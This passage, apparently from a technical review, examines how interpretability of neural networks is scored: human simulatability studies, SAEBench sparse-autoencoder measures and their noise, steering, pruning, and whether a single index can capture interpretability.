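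A click on a pixel with average activation scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call chance level. But random clicks average $0.75 - 0.5p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels with below-average activation. If that fraction is 80 percent, the average is only 0.35. People could also score well by clicking on the most prominent object without understanding the latent, and the score does not correct for this.

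In another task, people described the latent in words. A separate model scored how well each description fit the images, and the researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Click scores are out of 100 here.

| Model | Click score | Fit of description | Agreement between people | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
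| ViT-S (labeled images) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labeled images) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

On the first three measures, all four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the model of the same size trained on labeled images. Those measures correlated with each other at 0.80 to 0.84, which is some support for a single underlying quantity. Confidence did not fit the pattern, because people felt surest about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score and the least agreement.

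Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is largely independent of a model's capability, because they found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on three vision tasks. They tested only six models, which is too few to establish this. Interpretability's correlations with performance at dividing an image into labeled regions were −0.54 to −0.77, so they could easily have missed a real tradeoff. Models whose latents activate in small regions scored better on all three interpretability measures, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99.

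Colin and colleagues also argue that how well a unit matches named concepts can differ from how interpretable it is to people. They are criticizing Network Dissection, an older method that checks whether a unit activates on the pixels people have labeled "wheel", "grass" and so on. Like other label-based scores, it misses concepts that nobody labeled, including ones people recognize easily.

The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from comparing models with human perception, not with concept labels. Models that used the same image regions as people were not significantly more interpretable, nor were models that matched human judgments of fine visual similarity. Models that agreed more with people about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, did tend to have higher interpretability scores.

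An older test shows why the baseline matters. People saw some images that strongly activate a unit and some that weakly activate it, then chose which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones, which contain almost no information about the unit. People could still rule out wrong answers, and were right 60.0 percent of the time for one model (ResNet-50) and 53.6 percent for another (ViT-B/32). The published scores on the original test were 83 and 80 percent. Subtracting the baselines leaves 23 and 26.4 points, which reverses the ranking. Dividing these differences by the gap between each baseline and 100 percent, as Mayne and colleagues do, makes the models nearly equal, at 57.5 and 56.9 percent.

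### Language models as stand-ins for people

Using language models in place of people makes these tests much cheaper, as it does for scoring single units. Mayne and colleagues had five models predict the answers of 18 others on 7,000 pairs of questions, with and without explanations, for a total of about 1.26 million predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead trains two predictors, one with explanations in its input and one without, and takes the difference between their accuracies.

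The evidence is mixed on whether language models standing in for people make the same predictions people do. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On factual questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.50 between people. But these people had passed an exam and followed strict rules about what an explanation implies. In the freer test with 28 volunteers, the language-model judge made the same yes-or-no guess as people only about 60 percent of the time.

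The judges in that study also gained far more from explanations, about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, though on a larger set of questions. The judges could decline to guess, so part of the gain may have come from their being more willing to answer.

A language model standing in for a person can also predict correctly without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, using equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. Given only the task and the names of the classes, the simulator still matched the classifier more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets. A simulator that always gave the correct answer would match 50 percent of the time, so this one must have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably the two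 models find some of the same texts misleading. If so, balancing right and wrong outputs is less effective when language models make the predictions than when people do.

Explanations then made little difference. For a classifier that assigns biographies to professions, one method described "dentist" with words like "Ph.D." and "Professor", and another with "D.D.S." and "teeth". The average score on the medical professions was 0.712 with both methods.

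One remedy is to hide the class names behind labels such as "Class_0", but Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They tested an explanation containing only the predicted class's name. It reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon" but nothing about how the classifier works, and it still beat every real method. They recommend including such a baseline, testing more of the classifier's mistakes and choosing tasks that the simulator cannot easily solve on its own. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning. Stronger simulators might use explanations better but also need them less.

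An explanation may improve predictions of a model's answers even if a different model wrote it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a judge predicted which answers a model would extract from Wikipedia passages. Seeing the reasoning of Meta's Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2. Most of the benefit apparently came from information about the passage rather than about Llama 3.

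Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern with questions about health, income and ethics. Models' explanations of their own answers removed 11 to 37 percent of the predictors' errors. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, about nine-tenths of this benefit remained. They emphasize the rest, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. That seems reasonable, but the effect is much smaller than the total gain suggests. Also, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

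### When a false explanation predicts better

The apartment formulas show how simulatability can rise while faithfulness falls. Suppose the model uses all eight inputs, but someone explains it with the two-input formula, which adds \$350,000 per bathroom and \$1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount. This formula gives the model's rounded price for all ten ordinary apartments. People also predicted prices much better from two inputs than from eight, so replacing the true explanation with the false one should raise simulatability. But the false explanation leaves out six inputs that the model uses, so a seller relying on it would wrongly conclude that the total number of rooms does not affect the price.

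One reply is that many users need to predict the model. A buyer comparing ordinary apartments, for example, is better off with a rule they can apply in their head than with an accurate list of eight numbers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* goes further and defines understanding a model's rules as being able to predict its output. In a related argument, Mayne and colleagues say that gains in prediction are evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on similar inputs.

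The reply is strongest when the test inputs resemble those the user will encounter. Ten ordinary apartments would not expose the false explanation, but the eleventh apartment in the experiment would, because it has one bedroom and two bathrooms and the two formulas give it different prices. A counterfactual test that changes only the number of rooms could also expose it. An explanation that passes every test of outputs may still describe the wrong steps. This matters to an engineer who wants to change one of those steps, but hardly at all to someone who only needs to know what the model will answer.

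## Whether the scores rank models and dictionaries alike

If interpretability is one quantity, the scores in the last four sections should rank the same dictionaries in roughly the same order. The four dictionaries compared at the start of the report were too few to test this. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. The SAEs come in seven types, have 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 1,000, and were trained on one layer of either Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M.

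### Which SAEs win on which measure

Researchers who propose a new type of SAE usually show that it reconstructs activations better at the same L0. On that comparison, at an L0 below 100, the order from best to worst was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Although Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth on reconstruction, they had the best scores on five of the eight measures at an L0 between 40 and 200.

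| Measure | What it tests | Matryoshka best? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well with the SAE's output in place of the layer's? | No |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model predict from a description when a latent is active? | No |
| Unlearning | Does suppressing some latents remove dangerous biology knowledge and leave other knowledge intact? | No |
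| Sparse probing | Can one latent, or a few, pick out a labeled concept? | Yes |
| Absorption | Does a general latent stay active where a more specific one also applies? | Yes |
| RAVEL | Can swapping latents make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French? | Yes |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Does ablating a few latents stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender? | Yes |
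| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does ablating the latents for one profession damage only that profession's classifier? | Yes |

A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries. The smallest has to reconstruct the activations by itself, and each larger one adds more latents. This design favors general early latents but makes reconstruction somewhat worse. Matryoshka SAEs were best at separating concepts, but someone who chose an SAE by reconstruction alone would reject them.

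Other SAE types also rank differently depending on the measure. P-anneal SAEs score better than Gated SAEs on absorption but worse on loss recovered. ReLU SAEs score worst on loss recovered, but the widest ones with an L0 above 200 are the best at picking out a concept with a single latent.

Changing the size of a dictionary also moves the scores in different directions. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally raised loss recovered and automated interpretability, but for most dictionary types it worsened absorption and SCR, probably because a wide dictionary splits one concept among many latents. The best L0 also depends on the measure. Automated interpretability does best at low values, loss recovered, RAVEL, TPP and absorption at high values, and sparse probing and SCR in between. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They decline to combine the measures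 into a single score because any weights would be arbitrary and the result would hide these tradeoffs.

Matryoshka's advantage often disappears at an L0 above 200, and on SCR it does not appear in Pythia-160M at all. Karvonen and colleagues think this smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but it also means that part of the ranking depends on which model is used to compare the SAEs.

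### How much of the disagreement is noise

Two scores can rank SAEs differently just because both are noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited five of the SAEBench measures, along with sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Chanin first ran each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any variation between runs came from the measure.

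If $s$ is the standard deviation across runs, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. The smallest difference that counts as reliable at the 95 percent level is then

$$|\Delta|^* = t \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s,$$

where $t \approx 2.78$ allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs. The table gives results for an SAE with 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. The numbers in brackets are how many latents the test uses or ablates.

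| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes (5) | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR (10) | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing (1) | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP (50) | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR (500) | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

On TPP with 50 latents, an SAE that scores 0.09 and one that scores 0.17 are therefore indistinguishable after one run each. Automated interpretability scores vary much less between runs. Their threshold is 1.6 points on a scale of 100, well below the 5.6-point gap between dictionaries A and B. But these figures are for 1,000 latents per SAE. When Chanin scored only 200 latents of another Gemma Scope SAE, the scores varied roughly three times as much between runs.

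The stability of RAVEL's score is partly an artifact of averaging two numbers, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts unchanged. Each number has a standard deviation of almost 0.02, so their mean can have one as low as 0.001 only if they move in opposite directions from run to run.

Repeating the test lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs per SAE, Chanin replaces $s\sqrt{2}$ with $s\sqrt{2/S}$ and uses a smaller $t$ as $S$ grows. The formula gives a threshold of about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five, though Chanin reports lower values of $1.6s$ and $1.0s$. For SCR with 500 latents, five runs would lower the threshold from 0.086 to about 0.032.

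Next, Chanin tracked the scores as SAEs trained. One set had four very different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with one of each type using 50 active latents and the other 100. With 500 latents ablated, SCR and TPP both fell during training. Even with the usual 10 ablated, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, in one case at a rate that amounts to a drop of about 0.1 over the full 1.5 billion training tokens.

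Chanin takes the falling scores as a sign that they respond to something other than quality. This inference assumes that training improves everything worth measuring, which is close to assuming that quality is one quantity. But training only reduces reconstruction error and enforces sparsity, and an SAE could improve at both while getting worse at separating concepts. A falling score is therefore suspicious, but without an independent way to tell which SAEs are good, it doesn't show that the score is measuring something other than quality.

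### Tests with known features

Synthetic data allows a direct measure of how well an SAE has recovered the true features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on activations that are sparse sums of 16,384 known directions, some of them arranged in hierarchies. The measure pairs each latent with a true direction and averages the cosine similarities. The table shows how each score's ranking of the SAEs correlates with this measure. Sparse probing used 1, 4 or 16 latents, and the other scores were computed by ablating 10, 100 or 500.

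| Measure | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features beyond the SAE's capacity | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does well here, where the target concepts combine two or three features, but it saturates on single features. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 99 percent accuracy, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

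The third row is a control. An SAE with 4,096 latents should mostly learn the 4,096 most common features, so its score on rarer ones should depend little on its quality. Yet TPP correlated with quality better on the rarer features than on those the SAE could learn. SCR's correlation with quality changes sign depending on how many latents the tester ablates. Even with 10 latents ablated, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is much stronger evidence against SCR than its decline during training, and Chanin recommends using neither SCR nor TPP. Two of Matryoshka's five wins came from these two measures.

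Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so the synthetic data cannot validate them. The experiment also used one main method to generate synthetic features. SCR's correlation with quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variations of that method, so the exact figures may not hold for language models.

Chanin also measured true quality a second way, by checking whether each latent is active exactly when its feature is present. The two measures do not always favor the same L0. An SAE with many active latents can have the right directions but use them at the wrong times. So even when every feature is known, which SAE is better can depend on whether one cares more about a latent's direction or its timing.

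In another control, Chanin took a real SAE from Gemma 2 2B and shuffled the directions its latents add, so that the latent for one concept added the direction for another. He also replaced the SAE with a random one that had the same L0.

| Measure | Original | Shuffled directions | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
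| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The shuffled SAE is useless for reconstructing or steering the model, but the first three scores don't change, because they depend only on when latents are active. If these three ranked a set of SAEs alike, part of the reason could be that none of them measures the decoder. SCR and TPP, the two measures that Chanin advises against, do detect the problem, so a noisy measure can contain information that steadier ones lack.

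### Why similar SAEs produce less agreement

Chanin also calculated how well the measures agree with each other. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 among the four very different SAEs. It was only 0.08 among a second set of Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in having one, two, three or four levels, so an SAE's rank on one measure was almost no help in guessing its rank on another. Even sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten were negatively correlated, at −0.4.

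Noise alone could produce such a drop. Suppose that two scores measure exactly the same quality, each with its own random error. The correlation one expects to see between them is

$$R = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of true quality across the SAEs and $\sigma_e$ is that of the error. Set $\sigma_e$ to 1. If the SAEs vary a lot, with $\sigma_q = 3$, the correlation is $9/10 = 0.9$. If they are similar, with $\sigma_q = 0.5$, it is $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. The scores measure the same thing in both cases, but in the second case most of the variation in each is error.

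The second set of SAEs does fit this pattern. Chanin trained each of the four variants three times from different random starts to separate real differences between variants from luck in training. Only 7 of 34 measures showed a clear difference between variants: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL. For nine others, including SCR with ten latents, each of the three rounds of training produced a different winner. If each variant had been trained only once, the choice of the best one would have been mostly due to luck.

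Noise may not explain all of the drop, though. Before averaging, Chanin left out measures with a signal-to-noise ratio below 1. At a ratio of 1, half of the variation is noise, and two measures of the same quality should still correlate at about 0.5, far above the observed 0.08. But each average is based on only four SAEs or variants, and Chanin's noise estimate may miss some of the randomness in training. The low correlation could therefore mean that the measures capture different properties, or that they capture one property that hardly varies among these SAEs.

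Scores can also disagree across a wide range of SAEs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* correlated several scores across 246 of the SAEBench dictionaries, which vary widely in L0. Loss recovered and automated interpretability had a correlation of −0.66 overall and −0.88 among dictionaries with 4,000 latents. The reversal between dictionaries A and B is therefore part of a wider pattern, at least when L0 varies this much. Random error cannot explain such strong negative correlations, because it only pulls correlations toward zero.

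The same analysis found strong correlations between some scores that are meant to measure different things. RAVEL is meant to test whether latents keep facts separate, but its correlation with loss recovered was 0.97. TPP's was 0.77. The suggested reason is that an SAE has to capture a concept before either test can measure how cleanly it does so. An SAE that loses the information about which country Paris is in will fail RAVEL however well separated its latents are. RAVEL still measures something besides reconstruction, because Matryoshka SAEs did better on it than SAE types that reconstruct better.

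For comparison, three reconstruction measures that differ in little more than their formulas (squared error, variance explained and cosine similarity) ranked 610 SAEs almost identically, with absolute correlations of at least 0.97.

### Interpretability and steering

Researchers want monosemantic latents partly for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations as it generates text. Turning up a latent for cake should make the model talk about cake. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with higher automated interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five SAE types and six levels of L0.

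For each SAE, they steered with 100 latents. A language model gave each resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which looks at every pair of SAEs:

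$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked alike} - \text{pairs ranked oppositely}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Their version also corrects for ties. Over 4,005 pairs, $\tau$ was 0.298, with a 95 percent interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

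| Approximate L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Each column contains only 15 SAEs, and only the first column's agreement is clearly different from zero. The six columns average 0.165, with an interval that includes zero. Since this is lower than the overall 0.298, differences in L0 probably account for some of the overall agreement. A low L0 may improve both scores without either improving the other. The columns also combine three language models, which could raise or lower the agreement.

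The correlation may also be modest because most latents barely steer. The average steering scores for the three models were between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. To find latents that steer well, Wang and colleagues amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. Keeping only the latents with large changes raised the average scores to between 0.29 and 0.40.

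They then found a correlation of −0.069 between an SAE's interpretability and the percentage by which this selection raised its steering score. This shows that interpretability does not predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but it does not support their conclusion that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer best. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.20 gains 100 percent and one that improves from 0.20 to 0.36 gains 80 percent, but the second still steers much better. If more interpretable SAEs start out higher, they can have smaller percentage gains and remain ahead. The interpretability score also still describes the whole SAE rather than the selected latents.

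### Pruned vision models

Gao and colleagues found that language models trained with few nonzero weights have circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar loss. If compactness correlated with the other properties, removing weights should also make a model's units clearer and its explanations more faithful.

In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested this on DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Zhang removed up to 70 percent of the weights, starting with those that contributed least, judged by their size and typical inputs, and then trained the model a little more. Accuracy fell from 83.7 to 80.4 percent. For each of 100 categories, Zhang then searched for the smallest circuit that could distinguish it from the rest.

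| | Original model | 70 percent of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in the circuit (%) | 32.4 | 12.9 |
| Nodes in the circuit (%) | 29.0 | 41.6 |
| Circuit accuracy (%) | 89.1 | 89.6 |

The pruned model's circuits are 2.5 times smaller by number of edges but over 40 percent larger by number of nodes, so these two measures of compactness rank the pruned and original models in opposite orders. The drop in edges is also less impressive than it looks, because the edge percentages appear to be shares of the original model's edges, of which pruning left about 30 percent. A circuit with 12.9 percent of the original edges therefore uses about 43 percent of the remaining ones, compared with 32 percent before pruning.

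Zhang also proposes a single score for circuits, which multiplies the share of accuracy that the circuit retains by the share of nodes that it leaves out. The published scores are 0.780 for the pruned model and 0.602 for the original, but they match the formula only if it counts edges instead of nodes. Counting nodes, as the definition requires, gives about 0.52 for the pruned model and 0.63 for the original, which reverses the ranking.

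The other properties did not improve with compactness:

- Zhang took the 50 most important neurons for each category and measured how well each separates that category from the rest and how widely its responses spread over all categories. Neither changed consistently with pruning.
- SAE latents were slightly more selective after Zhang removed 10 percent of the weights, but not after larger cuts. The SAE also reconstructed the pruned model less well, reproducing 94 percent of the variation instead of 99.
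- Attribution maps highlight the pixels that supposedly drove a prediction. One test of their faithfulness adds pixels in order of importance and checks how quickly the model becomes confident, and another removes them and checks how quickly confidence drops. As pruning went from 30 to 70 percent, the first score got worse (0.714 to 0.663) and the second got better (about 0.200 to 0.175).

Pruning a finished model produces a circuit with fewer connections but more parts, and the parts are no easier to name. Zhang notes that a network trained to be sparse from the start, like those of Gao and colleagues, might be organized differently.

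A different intervention also changed some scores but not others. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza added a term to a vision transformer's training loss that encourages related neurons to sit near each other. At the strongest setting, clusters of neighboring neurons carried 2.79 times as much of the causal effect as random sets of the same size. SAEs trained on the model had an 11 percent lower L0, but far more of their latents were dead (almost never active). Monosemanticity scores for single neurons did not change.

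Ranka and colleagues suggest that these scores are insensitive to a real gain in interpretability, which would be a fault in the scores. But the scores may be right, and gathering a computation in one place may be different from giving each neuron one meaning. We cannot use the correlations to choose between these explanations, because under either one we would expect one score to rise and the other to stay the same.

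Measures collected from people can agree much more closely. In experiments by Colin and colleagues, three such measures correlated with each other at 0.80 or higher. But all three came from asking people about the same latents using the same sort of images, so we can infer little about circuit size or faithfulness from their agreement.

### Tradeoffs along L0 and improvements in method

Two scores can improve together even if they are negatively correlated across a set of SAEs. Much of the conflict between loss recovered and automated interpretability comes from L0, because allowing more active latents makes reconstruction easier but tends to make the latents harder to describe. A set of SAEs that differ mainly in L0 will therefore show a strong tradeoff. Adding enough SAEs that do well on both scores, like the one that beat dictionary A, would make the correlation positive without changing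 what either score measures.

Positive correlations are just as ambiguous. If low L0 helps both interpretability and steering, the two scores will agree across SAEs with different L0 even if they have nothing else in common. Comparing SAEs at the same L0 removes this explanation but narrows the range of quality, so noise hides more of any agreement. A convincing test would need many SAEs at each L0, several training runs of each, and repeated scoring to subtract the noise before comparing rankings. Chanin's second set comes closest, with three training runs per variant, but it has only four variants of one type.

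The evidence rules out the simplest version of the one-quantity view, in which any sound score would rank any collection of SAEs in the same order. A correlation of −0.88 is incompatible with that view unless reconstruction or predictability from a description is excluded from interpretability. Someone could defend excluding one of them, but only with an argument about what interpretability is for, because the correlations are not evidence about that.

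## Whether one number can stand for interpretability

Interpretability scores can be summarized in one number even when they disagree, just as a price index combines the prices of bread and fuel even when one rises as the other falls. But because the scores disagree, the number needs a justification. It could be that all the scores reflect a single underlying quantity, that bits can measure everything that matters about an explanation, or that explanations matter only for what people can do with them.

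### A common factor

People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists often explain this by a general factor. In the simplest model, each score $x_j$, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, is

$$x_j = \lambda_j\, g + e_j,$$

where $g$ is the general factor, the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly score $j$ depends on it, and $e_j$ is whatever is specific to that score. The correlation between two scores is then $\lambda_j\lambda_k$. If monosemanticity, compactness and faithfulness had loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their correlations would be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. A suitably weighted average of the three would estimate $g$ better than any one of them, because the specific parts would partly cancel.

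Tests of language models' abilities fit this picture well. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 configurations of frontier models on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and one weighted sum of the scores accounted for 79.4 percent of their variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also reports positive correlations between all pairs of six benchmarks, although the correlation between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge was only 0.04.

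Even here, one number loses information. A standard test for the number of factors found only one in Zhu's data. But when Zhu predicted each benchmark from the other eleven, three factors did slightly better than one with linear methods, which fit best, and worse with methods based on decision trees. The main factor also correlated with release date ($R^2 = 0.505$), so part of it reflects progress over time that raised all the scores together.

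For explanations, the evidence of a general factor is weaker. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyzed people's ratings of explanations on seven qualities, including completeness, trust and complexity. The first factor accounted for about 40.5 percent of the variance, and understandability depended mostly on the second. (The analysis deliberately spread variance across factors, so the contrast with 79.4 percent is partly an artifact.)

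Across the SAEBench dictionaries, loss recovered and automated interpretability had a correlation of −0.66. A single factor with only positive loadings would make every correlation positive. One factor could still produce the negative correlation if automated interpretability had a negative loading, but a dictionary with more of that factor would then reconstruct better and be harder to describe. That sounds like L0, which is a setting of the SAE, and not like interpretability.

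### Bits as a common unit

Description length doesn't require the scores to agree. If an explanation $E$ assigns probability $P(x \mid E)$ to the data $x$ that it should explain, the total cost in bits is

$$|E| - \log_2 P(x \mid E),$$

where $|E|$ is the length of the explanation and the second term is the length of the corrections it needs. Suppose one explanation takes 400 bits and needs 300 bits of corrections, while another takes 600 and needs 50. The longer explanation wins, by 650 to 700. Nobody had to choose a weight for accuracy, because a bit of correction costs the same as a bit of explanation.

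*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses nearly the same quantity, log accuracy minus complexity, to define when an explanation is hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this quantity. Each exception added to rescue a bad explanation makes it longer, so the exception helps only if it increases log accuracy by more than it increases complexity.

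Description length is the most principled single number available, but an SAE's code covers only a layer's activations, so a latent can shorten the code without affecting anything the model does later. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe such latents as effectively free parameters. Researchers also have to decide how precisely the corrections must restore the data. Bricken and colleagues found that a good total description length did not guarantee sensible latents.

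Length in bits is also only one way to measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, the first million digits of pi take over three million bits to write out digit by digit, but a short program can generate them.

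### Usefulness as a common currency

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a specified task. Suppose 20 percent of a company's models rely on a misleading clue. Releasing one of these costs 100, and blocking a sound model costs 20. Without explanations, the company should block everything, at an average cost of 16, since releasing everything would cost 20. Now suppose an explanation exposes 90 percent of the bad models and raises a false alarm about 10 percent of the sound ones. The average cost falls to

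$$0.2 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 100 + 0.8 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 20 = 3.6,$$

so the explanation is worth 12.4.

That figure assumes the company makes the best possible use of the explanation. Guo and colleagues distinguish it from two others. One is how much of the possible gain people's existing decisions miss. The other is how much their decisions actually improve when they get the explanation. If the reviewers ignore the explanation, this last figure is zero.

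Measuring an explanation by its usefulness weights every other property without anyone having to choose the weights. Muddled latents and long explanations lower usefulness if they make reviewers misread the result, and unfaithfulness lowers it if it causes missed flaws or false alarms. But the weights hold for only one task, so the same explanation can have a different score for each task. In the apartment example, the false two-input formula was more useful than the true one to a buyer comparing ordinary apartments, and less useful to a seller deciding whether to add a room.

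### Arguments for several properties

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton argues that people want interpretations when a model's score leaves out something they care about. A hiring algorithm should be productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write ethics and legality into its training objective. If people could state the exact tradeoff between such aims, they could train the model on it directly and would have less need to interpret it. This raises a difficulty for any formula that reduces interpretability to a single score, because it assumes that someone has already worked out part of that tradeoff.

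The aims can also conflict. Lipton notes that the credit-scoring company FICO cites interpretability as a reason for using a simple type of model. Applicants can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming more likely to repay loans. An explanation that includes this helps the applicant but could make the lender's predictions worse.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* derives five criteria from the single goal that the latents should be suitable units for explaining what a model does. The last column illustrates what each criterion adds.

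| Criterion | Requirement | A dictionary that fails only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two latents stand for the same concept | It has two latents for the color red |
| Completeness | Every concept has a latent | It has no latent for red |
| Monosemanticity | Each latent stands for one concept | One latent covers Socrates and Los Angeles |
| No dead units | Every latent stands for something | Thousands of its latents never activate |
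| Sparsity per input | Few latents are active at once | A thousand clear latents are active on one word |

Apart from sparsity, the criteria amount to a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, but that goal doesn't determine how a single score should rank dictionaries that fall short of it. If a layer has 100 concepts and the dictionary has 90 latents, the dictionary can leave out ten concepts or give ten latents a second meaning, either of which could be ranked as worse. Some criteria also seem less important than others, since a reader never has to look at a dead latent. And meeting all five does not show that later layers use the latents, as the paper acknowledges.

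Olah divides concerns about SAEs and transcoders into mechanistic faithfulness and simplicity, and considers faithfulness more serious. A faithful but complicated transcoder takes more work to understand, but what people learn from it is true, whereas a simple one that uses a different mechanism from the model's makes it easier to learn something false. This is a good argument against any index in which extra simplicity can make up for missing faithfulness. Olah thinks faithfulness is probably a matter of degree, though, so the argument doesn't justify treating it as a pass-or-fail test.

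Ayonrinde and Jaburi also put some requirements before others. A mechanistic explanation has to concern the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain and make testable predictions. Only explanations that do all of this are worth comparing on what they call explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Several of these virtues are missing from the usual scores. One is co-explanation, or how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than separately:

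$$\log_2 \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

If an explanation gives each of two behaviors a probability of 1/2 but implies that they always occur together, their joint probability is 1/2 instead of 1/4, so co-explanation is one bit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find circuit research weak on co-explanation because researchers usually explain one task at a time. An account of induction heads that applies to many tasks does better. Two circuits could have the same size and faithfulness but differ in co-explanation.

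### Construct validity

A list of distinct properties does not show that existing scores distinguish them. Psychologists check this by examining construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the property it is supposed to measure. Measures of one property should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of a different property (discriminant validity). Ideally, researchers measure every property by every method, because two scores that share a method can agree for that reason alone. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) cautions that such checks can indicate only whether there is an underlying property, or how many there are.

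Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran these checks on 56 benchmarks, using 53 models, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same ability. Sometimes a shared format, such as multiple choice, mattered more to the correlation than a shared concept. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

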